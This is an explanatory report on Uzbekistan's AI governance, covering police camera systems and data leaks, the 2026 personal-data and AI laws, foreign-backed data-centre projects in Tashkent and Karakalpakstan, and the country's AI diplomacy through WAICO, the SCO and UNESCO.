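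In December 2025 the American technology site TechCrunch reported that anyone on the internet could access part of the national road-camera system without a password. The security researcher Anurag Sen had found millions of images and videos, as well as vehicle movements and camera coordinates, according to Kun.uz's *Interior Ministry responds to reports on alleged vulnerabilities in road camera platform* (2025). TechCrunch named Maxvision, a company in Shenzhen, as the system's developer.

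The Interior Ministry denied TechCrunch's report, saying that its specialists had found no exposed personal data and that drivers can see footage of their own offences through a unique link. According to the Tashkent Times, the road police later said TechCrunch had found a test server that held "simulated materials" for trying out new devices. They said the server held photographs of vehicles but no personal data, and that they had since secured it and the systems connected to it.

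In that explanation, the police conceded most of the story: an outsider had reached a police server, and they closed it afterwards. Their argument about scale is stronger, since TechCrunch's article mentioned about 100 cameras and the country has more than 5,000 for traffic offences. They were less convincing about tracking, because a police officer said that the system records only the moment of an offence but also mentioned separate servers, on a closed network, that record vehicle movements.

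A second incident, in January 2026, involved three state agencies that officials have not named. bne IntelliNews' *Uzbekistan investigates dark web leak of 15mn citizens’ personal data* (2026) reported online claims that hackers had taken the personal data of 15 million people, possibly through a weakness in the state's identity system. The Minister of Digital Technologies put the figure at about 60,000. Kun.uz's *Minister Shermatov comments on recent cyberattack and personal data leak* reported this as the number of citizens affected, but the Tashkent Times reported that he meant individual records, such as a name or an address, and that the estimate was preliminary. The number of people affected could therefore be lower than 60,000.

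The ministry reset passwords for OneID, the login for state services, and let users decide whether other systems may receive their data, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Uzbek Minister Says No Evidence of 15 Million Citizens’ Data Leak* (2026). This helps someone applying for a certificate, but not someone walking past a police camera, because nobody asks for consent there.

### Do the cameras make people safer?

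Officials say the system helps police arrive faster and catch more offenders. The president's office credited the Tashkent centre with solving 925 crimes soon after they happened and with response times of three to five minutes. It gave no earlier figures for comparison. In 2026 it added that sharing the platform had saved several hundred billion soums of public money.

Crimes in the Tashkent metro fell from 1,253 to 670 in 2019, a year in which police detained 12 wanted people, according to Kun.uz's *Security cameras with face recognition function installed at metro stations in Tashkent* (2019). This is weak evidence that face recognition reduced crime, because it was only on trial at some stations, the metro was installing ordinary modern cameras at the same time, and 12 detentions can hardly explain 583 fewer crimes.

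Huawei has made similar claims elsewhere. It said that crime fell by 46% in the parts of Kenya its systems covered. But *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Kenyan police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

The argument is easier to accept for road cameras. Since July 2024, the rules have directed new cameras to places where people are most at risk: near schools, at crossings on wide roads, before railway crossings and wherever accidents happen more than three times a year, according to Kun.uz's *Cameras recording traffic violations to be installed near schools and pedestrian crossings* (2024). The right test would be whether deaths or injuries fall at those places.

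The president seems unsure that police technology is working. On 27 January 2026, the day he toured the Safe City exhibition, he criticised the deputy interior minister responsible for IT for a lack of tangible results, according to Dunyo IA's *President of Uzbekistan chaired a videoconference meeting on creating a safe environment* (2026). He also said investigators had found 186 billion soums of embezzlement in the ministry's procurement, though he did not link the embezzlement to cameras.

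Researchers worry most about who controls the system. Erica Marat, who studies policing in the region, wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that governments were buying these technologies with little public debate or oversight and could use them against dissent. She also saw a possible benefit in automatic fines, which leave a traffic officer less room to ask for a bribe. Hashimova pointed out that cameras can also record how the police behave.

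The fear about dissent has some basis in the ministry's own plans. In 2022, a specialist from its Cybersecurity Centre presented a citywide face-recognition project that he said would help prevent risks including disease, crime, terrorism and "unrest", according to Kun.uz's *Tashkent to introduce face recognition system based on biometric data* (2022). Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uzbekistan* (2026) describes unfounded criminal charges against activists and bloggers, including for insulting the president online. These cases show why a critic of the government might not want to be recognised at a protest, but they concern speech and aren't evidence that police misused cameras.

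The clearest evidence of problems concerns security and money. A server was left exposed, and the government has also had to act against private companies that run road cameras. In 2025 it ordered an inspection of every device and measures to stop operators misusing them and to protect personal data, according to Kun.uz's *Government to dismantle unauthorized and non-compliant traffic cameras* (2025).

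### Where personal data must stay

The main privacy statute is the 2019 law "On Personal Data", which governs how companies and state bodies handle personal information. Since 2021 it has required citizens' personal data to be stored on servers inside Uzbekistan, a rule known as data localisation.

The government enforced that duty, which was meant to protect users' data, against foreign platforms. In July 2021 it blocked Skype, Twitter, TikTok, VKontakte and WeChat for failing to comply. It unblocked them in August 2022, except for TikTok, which was still blocked when Welch wrote in June 2025.

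Law No. 1125 of 26 March 2026 narrows the duty. Three kinds of data must still stay in the country: biometric data, genetic data, and data about users of local telecoms services. A company may store other personal data abroad by one of three routes, which the Tashkent law firm Vakhidov & Partners sets out in *Amendments and Additions Introduced to the Law “On Personal Data”*:

- The foreign country is on a Cabinet list of states that protect personal data adequately.
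- The company adopts standard contract clauses, or binding rules for its whole corporate group, that meet the regulator's requirements.
- The company follows international data-management standards that the regulator has approved.

The Cabinet had not approved its list when the firm published its summary, so no one could use the first route yet. The reform should still help Uzbek startups that keep customer records with foreign cloud providers.

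It changes less for the police. The facial data that their software compares is biometric, so it must stay in Uzbekistan unless an exemption applies. But the localisation rule governs where the data is stored. It doesn't protect the data from careless administrators within the country or limit how often the police may search for a face.

### What the AI law and the ethics rules add

Law No. 1115 of 21 January 2026 defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive abilities, such as learning and problem-solving, and produce results comparable to those of human intellectual work. Face recognition fits this definition fairly easily, but a simple speed camera probably doesn't.

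Under the law, AI systems must not harm people's life, health, freedom, honour or dignity. The most important rule for policing is that nobody may rely solely on AI for legally significant decisions that affect human rights and freedoms.

Using AI to process personal data unlawfully, or to spread it in the media or online, carries a fine of 20.6 million to 41.2 million soums (roughly $1,700 to $3,400), according to Kun.uz. The offender also loses the equipment used. As Vakhidov & Partners describe the law, these fines don't apply to an official who lets the software decide. Website owners and bloggers have a new duty to stop others from using their pages for unlawful AI processing.

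The ethics rules are more detailed. The Minister of Digital Technologies issued them in March, and they took effect on 17 June 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, they are binding despite their name. People must be able to review an AI system's output, and a person must make the final decision. The rules repeat the ban on relying only on AI and extend it to medical decisions, including diagnosis and treatment.

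Developers and the organisations that introduce AI systems must make their algorithms understandable, prevent bias, protect personal data, publish a user guide and warn users that the results may be wrong. Users must follow the instructions and protect the data, and may ask for an explanation of how the algorithm works, according to the law firm's summary and Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan introduces ethical guidelines for AI use*. Neither mentions a penalty for breaking the rules.

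### A camera match and a police stop

Suppose a police bus in Tashkent passes a woman on her way to work, and its software matches her face to that of a wanted person. Officers receive her picture and location. They stop her, check her passport, see the mistake and let her go half an hour later.

The officers saw the match on a screen and decided to stop her, so the match by itself is probably not a "decision" under Law No. 1115. The stop restricts her freedom, so there is a good argument that it is legally significant. In that case, the police would have broken the law if the match was their only reason for stopping her.

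They would answer that a person made the final decision, and the wording of the rules allows that answer. An officer who compares the two photographs for a minute has reviewed the match, but arguably so has one who glances at the alert and walks over. Neither the law nor the ethics rules, as summarised, says how much checking is enough. The passport check is a proper human review, but by then she has lost half an hour.

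The police could find it harder to show that traffic fines comply with the ban. A fine is plainly a legally significant decision, and software must interpret a picture to detect some of the offences the new systems cover, such as driving without a seat belt. According to a headline on Kun.uz, the cameras were also due to start recording penalty points against drivers rather than owners in April 2026. If no officer looks at the picture before the notice goes out, it is hard to see how the fine complies.

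The personal data law never covered state secrets, and Law No. 1125 also exempts information related to defence and national security. An ordinary search for a thief shouldn't be exempt, but a search for someone on an extremism list might be, and the police could argue that the whole database is. If the exemption applied, the woman would lose the law's protection, including the rule that keeps her biometric data in the country. The fine for unlawful AI processing would also be hard to apply, because the law that makes such processing unlawful wouldn't cover it.

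The ban on relying only on AI should still apply, because it is in a different statute, the law on informatisation. The police may not need the exemption for cars. After the TechCrunch report, they said that a number plate is not personal information, although they use it to find out whom to fine.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the legal protection. The right to an explanation belongs to users of an AI system, and on an ordinary reading the user here is the police officer, not the woman in the picture. The published summaries mention no requirement for officers to tell her that software picked her out, so she may never learn that she has grounds for a complaint under the AI law.

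If she did find out, she would have few independent bodies to complain to. The Ministry of Digital Technologies is responsible for AI under the law, but its main job is to promote the technology, and it would have to confront a more powerful ministry. When TechCrunch reported the exposed cameras, the Interior Ministry's own Cybersecurity Centre handled the complaint and found nothing wrong. A court could re-examine the case, but the police hold the evidence she would need.

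In January 2026 the president announced that the Ministry of Justice would begin a "legal audit" of law-enforcement agencies and that officials would draft a law on their work. Either the audit or the law could require the police to record every stop that begins with a camera match and how many of those matches are wrong.

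## With whom does Uzbekistan work on AI, and what does it argue for abroad?

Uzbekistan depends on foreign companies for AI, as its police do for cameras. Most of the money under discussion is for data centres, the buildings that house the servers AI systems run on. Their size is usually given in megawatts (MW), the electrical power they can supply or draw. Officials have announced projects worth billions of dollars since 2024, but construction is well documented for only one large project, a Saudi company's data centre in Tashkent.

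| Project | Partner | Planned size | Announced cost | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-1, Tashkent | DataVolt (Saudi Arabia) | 12 MW | $150 million | under construction |
| Later expansion | DataVolt | 500 MW in total | $3 billion more | proposed |
| Computing centre, Karakalpakstan | Shanghai LinkWise (China) | 60 MW, later 300 MW | $700 million, later up to $2.8 billion more | action plan signed |
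| Data centre, Karakalpakstan | Keycore (Taiwan) | not given | $130.9 million | framework agreement signed |
| Nukus data park | several investors | 1,000 MW | $10 billion | planned |
| Offers made in December 2026 | Veon, Vision Invest, Yandex and others | not given | $14 billion | proposed |

### DataVolt in Tashkent

TAS-1 has had two groundbreaking ceremonies. The first was on 2 May 2024, when the plan was for 10 MW, according to UzDaily's *DataVolt starts building a data center in Uzbekistan* (2024). The president led the second on 21 October 2025, according to Kun.uz's *President Mirziyoyev launches construction of $150 million data center in Tashkent*. By then the plan had grown to 12 MW at the same price.

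Construction was still at an early stage in August 2025. 5 Capitals' *Environmental and Social Impact Assessment* (2025), a consultancy's study for DataVolt, found that the builders had finished digging and were ready to pour the foundations. Work on a battery station next door had stopped until permits arrived, and work on the underground power line had not begun.

The loan is the best evidence that the project is serious. In June 2026 DataVolt announced up to $150 million over 12 years from four development lenders, one German, one French and two international. More than half of it, up to $78 million, comes from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, according to its *DataVolt, Узбекистан* (2026). If the project fails, the lenders can claim only its own assets and income, so they had good reason to examine it closely. The project's total cost has probably risen, however.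 Early Warning System's *DataVolt Uzbekistan (EBRD-56480)* (2026), an entry in a database of development-bank projects, puts it at $250 million.

DataVolt expected the first phase to be ready by the end of 2026 and the second in late 2027. The second phase has slipped by at least six months from the March 2027 completion date in the 2025 study.

The state owns 5% of the project company through IT Park, and DataVolt's company in the United Arab Emirates owns the rest. The Ministry of Digital Technologies also leases out the land for 25 years.

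TAS-1 may do less AI work than its publicity suggests. The design has six floors of 250 racks, with each rack drawing 8 kilowatts on average. One Nvidia DGX B200 server, the type that probably makes up the state supercomputer, can draw about 14 kilowatts. DataVolt plans liquid cooling for dense AI equipment, so some racks could draw much more than the average, but others would then have to draw less.

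The centre's first known tenant also suggests ordinary business use. Beeline Uzbekistan, a phone operator owned by the telecoms group Veon, signed a memorandum to become one of the centre's largest customers, according to W.Media's *Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan attracting global investments into AI and digital infrastructure*. Telecoms users' data must stay in the country even after the 2026 localisation reform, so Beeline needs local servers whatever happens to AI. The two companies will also study a second data centre in Bukhara, according to Li Yubo and Yang Cheng (2026), researchers at Shanghai International Studies University who wrote a guide to Uzbekistan's AI industry for Chinese firms.

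The expansion to 500 MW is much less certain. The building and its battery station occupy just over half a hectare, far too little space for 500 MW. In 2024 DataVolt was planning a 250 MW centre on 25 hectares in New Tashkent, a district under construction outside the capital, and The Startup Scene's *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre* describes two centres of that capacity. The "expansion" probably refers to those two centres. At $3 billion, it would cost about $6 million per megawatt, half the announced price per megawatt of TAS-1. The lower figure may exclude the servers or be an early guess.

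### What Karakalpakstan offers investors

The government wants the largest data centres in Karakalpakstan, which has strong winds, plenty of land and very few technology jobs. Decree No. 189 of October 2025 offers foreign investors special terms there for projects above $100 million. UzA's *Uzbekistan offers tax-free regime for $100 mln AI and data projects* lists the main ones:

- **Imports:** no customs duty or value-added tax on servers, AI chips and cooling systems that Uzbekistan doesn't make.
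- **Taxes:** no profit, property or land tax until 2040 for companies registered with IT Park, and no tax on dividends paid to foreign shareholders.
- **Electricity:** a fixed price of 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, before value-added tax.
- **Connections:** roads, power, water, gas and fibre-optic lines at the state's expense, if investors put in at least 25% of their own capital.
- **Payments:** direct transfers to foreign suppliers without going through a local bank account.

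In return, operators must cut their power use by 20% at peak hours and install batteries covering 30–35% of their load.

The electricity price could become the most expensive promise. A 60 MW centre running at full power all year would use about 526 million kilowatt-hours, for which its operator would pay $26 million. For a gigawatt of capacity, the bill would be about $440 million. If supplying that gigawatt cost one cent per kilowatt-hour more than the fixed price, the shortfall would be $88 million a year. UzA doesn't say in its account of the decree who would cover it.

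Local people may get little in return. Data centres need many workers to build them but few to run them. 5 Capitals expected up to 450 workers at the peak of construction in Tashkent and fewer afterwards. Most taxes are waived until 2040, so the benefit to Karakalpakstan depends heavily on whether other technology companies follow.

### The Chinese investor and the Nukus park

Shanghai LinkWise Data Intelligence has the most detailed plan in the region. In November 2025 the company, Uzbekistan's Ministry of Digital Technologies and Karakalpakstan's government agreed an action plan for a 60 MW computing centre, with another 240 MW to follow, according to the ministry's *Action Plan Signed in Karakalpakstan for Construction of Modular Intelligent Computing Center* (2025). Construction was due to start in 2026, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *A Center for Artificial Intelligence and Advanced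 Computing Technologies to Be Established*, and the second phase would take three more years. An action plan is a stronger commitment than a memorandum, but it doesn't show that construction has started.

The Taiwanese company Keycore is at a similar stage. It signed a framework agreement with Karakalpakstan's parliament, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *Next-generation AI-powered data center to be built in Karakalpakstan*. The agreed $130.9 million is just enough to qualify for the incentives.

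Officials now also want a 600-hectare "Nukus data park" near the regional capital, supplied with 1 gigawatt of renewable power. UzA's *“Nukus data-parki”da 10 milliard dollarlik loyihalar joylaştiriladi* (2026) values the projects the park is expected to host at $10 billion.

The state news agency, UzA, also reported on 3 December that data-centre projects worth $3 billion had "begun" in Karakalpakstan with foreign partners, which it did not name (*Raqamli texnologiyalar va sunʼiy intellekt*, 2026). The two phases of LinkWise's project would together cost $3.5 billion, so that project probably accounts for much of the total. In that case, "begun" may mean signed and in preparation.

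The $14 billion from the same day is even less firm, since it comes from "proposals" that Veon, Vision Invest, the Russian internet company Yandex and others made at a meeting with the president. He said the industry could attract $20 billion in the coming years. Veon owns Beeline Uzbekistan and Vision Invest owns DataVolt, so some of the $14 billion may be plans officials had already announced.

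The investment totals have changed quickly. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan to Invest Over US$5 Billion in AI Development in Karakalpakstan* describes a presidential decree on Karakalpakstan that aimed to attract more than $5 billion for AI and increase the region's computing capacity tenfold in five years. Euronews' *ICT Week puts $6bn AI data-centre pipeline in focus* (2026) reports a national pipeline of $6 billion in September 2026. Adding these figures together would count some projects more than once.

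Li and Yang warn Chinese companies not to treat spoken interest as proof of demand in Uzbekistan, and advise them to find out who will pay before they invest. The Uzbek government would also do well to confirm who will pay before it relies on its investors' offers.

### Power, water and chips

The Nukus park cannot run at scale without a new power connection. The Energy Ministry plans a large substation and power lines to link the data centres with 3.3 gigawatts of wind farms, according to UzA's *Qoraqalpog‘istonda 1 GVt quvvatli data-markazlar tashkil etiladi* (2026). The first stage is due in the second half of 2027 and the rest a year later. The ministry says the new lines will meet the park's needs without affecting other users.

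Wind farms of that size could supply a gigawatt on average if they produced about 30% of their maximum output over the year. But data centres also need power all night and on still days. Batteries can cover short gaps, but during longer ones the park would have to either switch off or draw on the national grid, where it would compete with homes and factories for power.

TAS-1 has the same problem on a smaller scale. DataVolt wants more than 95% of its electricity to be green, but will buy it through the national grid and keep diesel generators for emergencies. 5 Capitals expects the generators to run for no more than 200 hours a year.

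Water has received much less public attention than power. Karakalpakstan is a dry region at the lower end of the Amu Darya river, beside what remains of the Aral Sea. Data centres cooled by evaporation can use a lot of water, while closed systems need far less but usually use more electricity. The state has promised investors water pipes, but the Energy Ministry's announcement about the Nukus park mentions neither the cooling method nor the expected water consumption. 5 Capitals' summary gives no figure for water use in Tashkent either. Lenders or officials should ask how much water the Nukus park will use before construction begins.

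Chips are the hardest problem for the government to solve alone. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and US export rules issued in October 2023 required a licence to ship the most advanced ones to Uzbekistan. The rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, which could be a serious obstacle for LinkWise. LinkWise could use Chinese chips instead, but its customers might then have to adapt software written for Nvidia's.

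The state already has some Nvidia equipment, so small orders have got through. But 60 MW could power about 4,000 DGX B200 servers, not counting cooling, and the Nukus park would need many times that number.

Uzbekistan has an agreement with Nvidia, but it doesn't guarantee a supply of computing power. According to the Government of Uzbekistan's *The Republic of Uzbekistan Launches Major AI Initiative with NVIDIA*, the ministry was considering up to about 1 MW for two clusters in 2026, "subject to separate agreements and availability". Nvidia also promised advice on AI governance and industry, but only from public or non-confidential information.

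Even if the large centres open, Uzbek startups may not be able to afford to use them. Euronews found that a lack of affordable computing power was still holding local companies back. As UzA describes them, the incentives don't require investors to reserve capacity for Uzbek firms. A foreign owner may earn more by selling computing power abroad.

### Partners in research, training and finance

South Korea's main contribution is in research. Seoul National University is helping to set up an institute for AI industry and research at New Uzbekistan University in Tashkent, with a budget of $10 million. UzA reports that the institute will support AI laboratories at 21 universities. If it trains teachers at those universities, it could do more to ease the country's shortage of specialists than another short online course would.

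Uzbekistan also works with US companies and universities. In June 2026 more than 120 Uzbek managers and officials took part in an AI course from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, OpenAI's training arm and the Silk Road Innovation Hub, according to Li and Yang. The course and the Nvidia agreement give Uzbekistan useful contacts, but neither makes it a member of a US-led AI alliance or obliges the US government to approve chip exports.

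The United Arab Emirates has mostly helped with skills. It was a partner in One Million Uzbek Coders, the online programming course that came before the current AI training programme.

China's role is wider and includes investment. The Chinese internet company Tencent was one of two lead investors in a funding round of nearly $70 million in August 2025 for Uzum, a large Uzbek online shopping and banking group that uses AI to detect fraud. Oman's sovereign wealth fund led a larger round in March 2026. IT Park has also opened a centre in Shanghai, which Li and Yang recommend as a first stop for Chinese AI companies. They say it is useful for checking information and meeting partners, but warn that it won't bring orders by itself.

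### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Uzbekistan has also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's main diplomatic project on AI. Its Minister of Digital Technologies signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Uzbek Ministry of Justice's *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and is separate from the United Nations, according to Caixin Global. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

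The organisation is meant to help countries share technology and experience and agree on common approaches to safe AI. It is too new to have much of a record. At its launch, China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional blocs, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Even if the other 28 founders took every training place, each would get an average of about 36 a year. That could help a ministry train its own experts, but it is tiny compared with Uzbekistan's training programme.

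Membership seems to commit Uzbekistan to little so far. The Justice Ministry's announcement mentions cooperation and exchange, but no membership fee, binding technical standard or inspection. The Ministry of Digital Technologies, which is responsible for AI, described the preparatory talks in equally general terms in *Minister of Digital Technologies Participates in Preparatory Session* (2026). Nothing in the published aims stops Uzbekistan from buying Nvidia chips. If members later agree on standards, however, the commitments could grow, and Uzbekistan might have to choose between Chinese-backed rules and those its American suppliers prefer.

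Kazakhstan joined with a more specific request. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office.

### Proposals to neighbours

Uzbekistan's own proposals are mostly about sharing data and hosting meetings in Tashkent. Mirziyoyev (2026), in *Address by the President of the Republic of Uzbekistan Shavkat Mirziyoyev*, told the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation on 1 September that it should be among WAICO's first partners. The organisation's members are China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Belarus and four Central Asian states. He suggested an open collection of data in the members' languages and offered to host an AI forum in Tashkent in 2027.

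Sharing language data is his most practical idea. Uzbek has far less digital text than Russian or Chinese, and a shared collection could help developers build systems that translate between the region's languages. Its value would depend on how much each government contributed and whether private companies could use it.

In May he had put a longer list of proposals to the Organization of Turkic States, whose members include Türkiye, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. They included a network for AI cooperation, a "Digital Turkic Corridor" for exchanging data, a technology forum in Tashkent, and AI to spot droughts early and help manage shared rivers. The official account (President of Uzbekistan, 2026) says the leaders adopted a declaration afterwards but doesn't say which of these proposals it included. He also invited the other members to join a venture fund that Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan are setting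 up for young people's startups.

### UNESCO in Samarkand

Uzbekistan's largest diplomatic event of 2025 was the General Conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, but it had only a limited connection with AI. Uzbekistan offered to host the 43rd session, which met in Samarkand from 30 October to 13 November. It was the first held outside Paris since the Sofia session of 1985.

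There the member states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, a set of principles for devices that read or change activity in the brain and nervous system. AI makes such devices more powerful because it can find patterns in brain signals that a person would miss. The recommendation calls for clear consent and strong protection of brain data. It advises against non-medical use on children and warns that employers might use the technology to monitor staff. UNESCO's recommendations guide national laws but don't bind states as a treaty would.

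Uzbekistan hosted the vote on UNESCO's neurotechnology standard but did not write the text. UNESCO's members had asked for the standard in 2023, an international group of experts prepared the first draft, and governments negotiated it in Paris in May 2025. The members had adopted UNESCO's equivalent standard on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Samarkand meeting gave Uzbekistan prestige and contacts, but the neurotechnology standard is not evidence of the country's influence on AI rules.

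### What officials say about the dangers

Mirziyoyev mostly presents AI as a way to raise living standards. He told investors in June 2026 that the main task was to improve life for the whole population through education, public services and business, according to UzA's *O‘zbekiston xalqaro raqamli texnologiyalar markazi tashkil etilmoqda* (2026). He also cited a forecast by foreign experts that AI would add at least $10 billion in value over five years.

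His proposals to the Turkic states included a cybersecurity alliance to fight terrorism, extremism and attacks on digital infrastructure. But neither his Shanghai Cooperation Organisation address nor the official account of the Turkic summit mentions that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, or proposes tests or limits for them. The Justice Ministry's support for "safe, responsible, and inclusive" AI is too general to count as a position on those risks.

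Guterres warned at the WAICO launch that AI could destabilise global security, and he asked governments to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable for harm. Uzbekistan doesn't build the most advanced models, so it has little direct power over the companies that do. It could still support common tests through WAICO, which would help its ministries decide which foreign systems are safe to buy and use.
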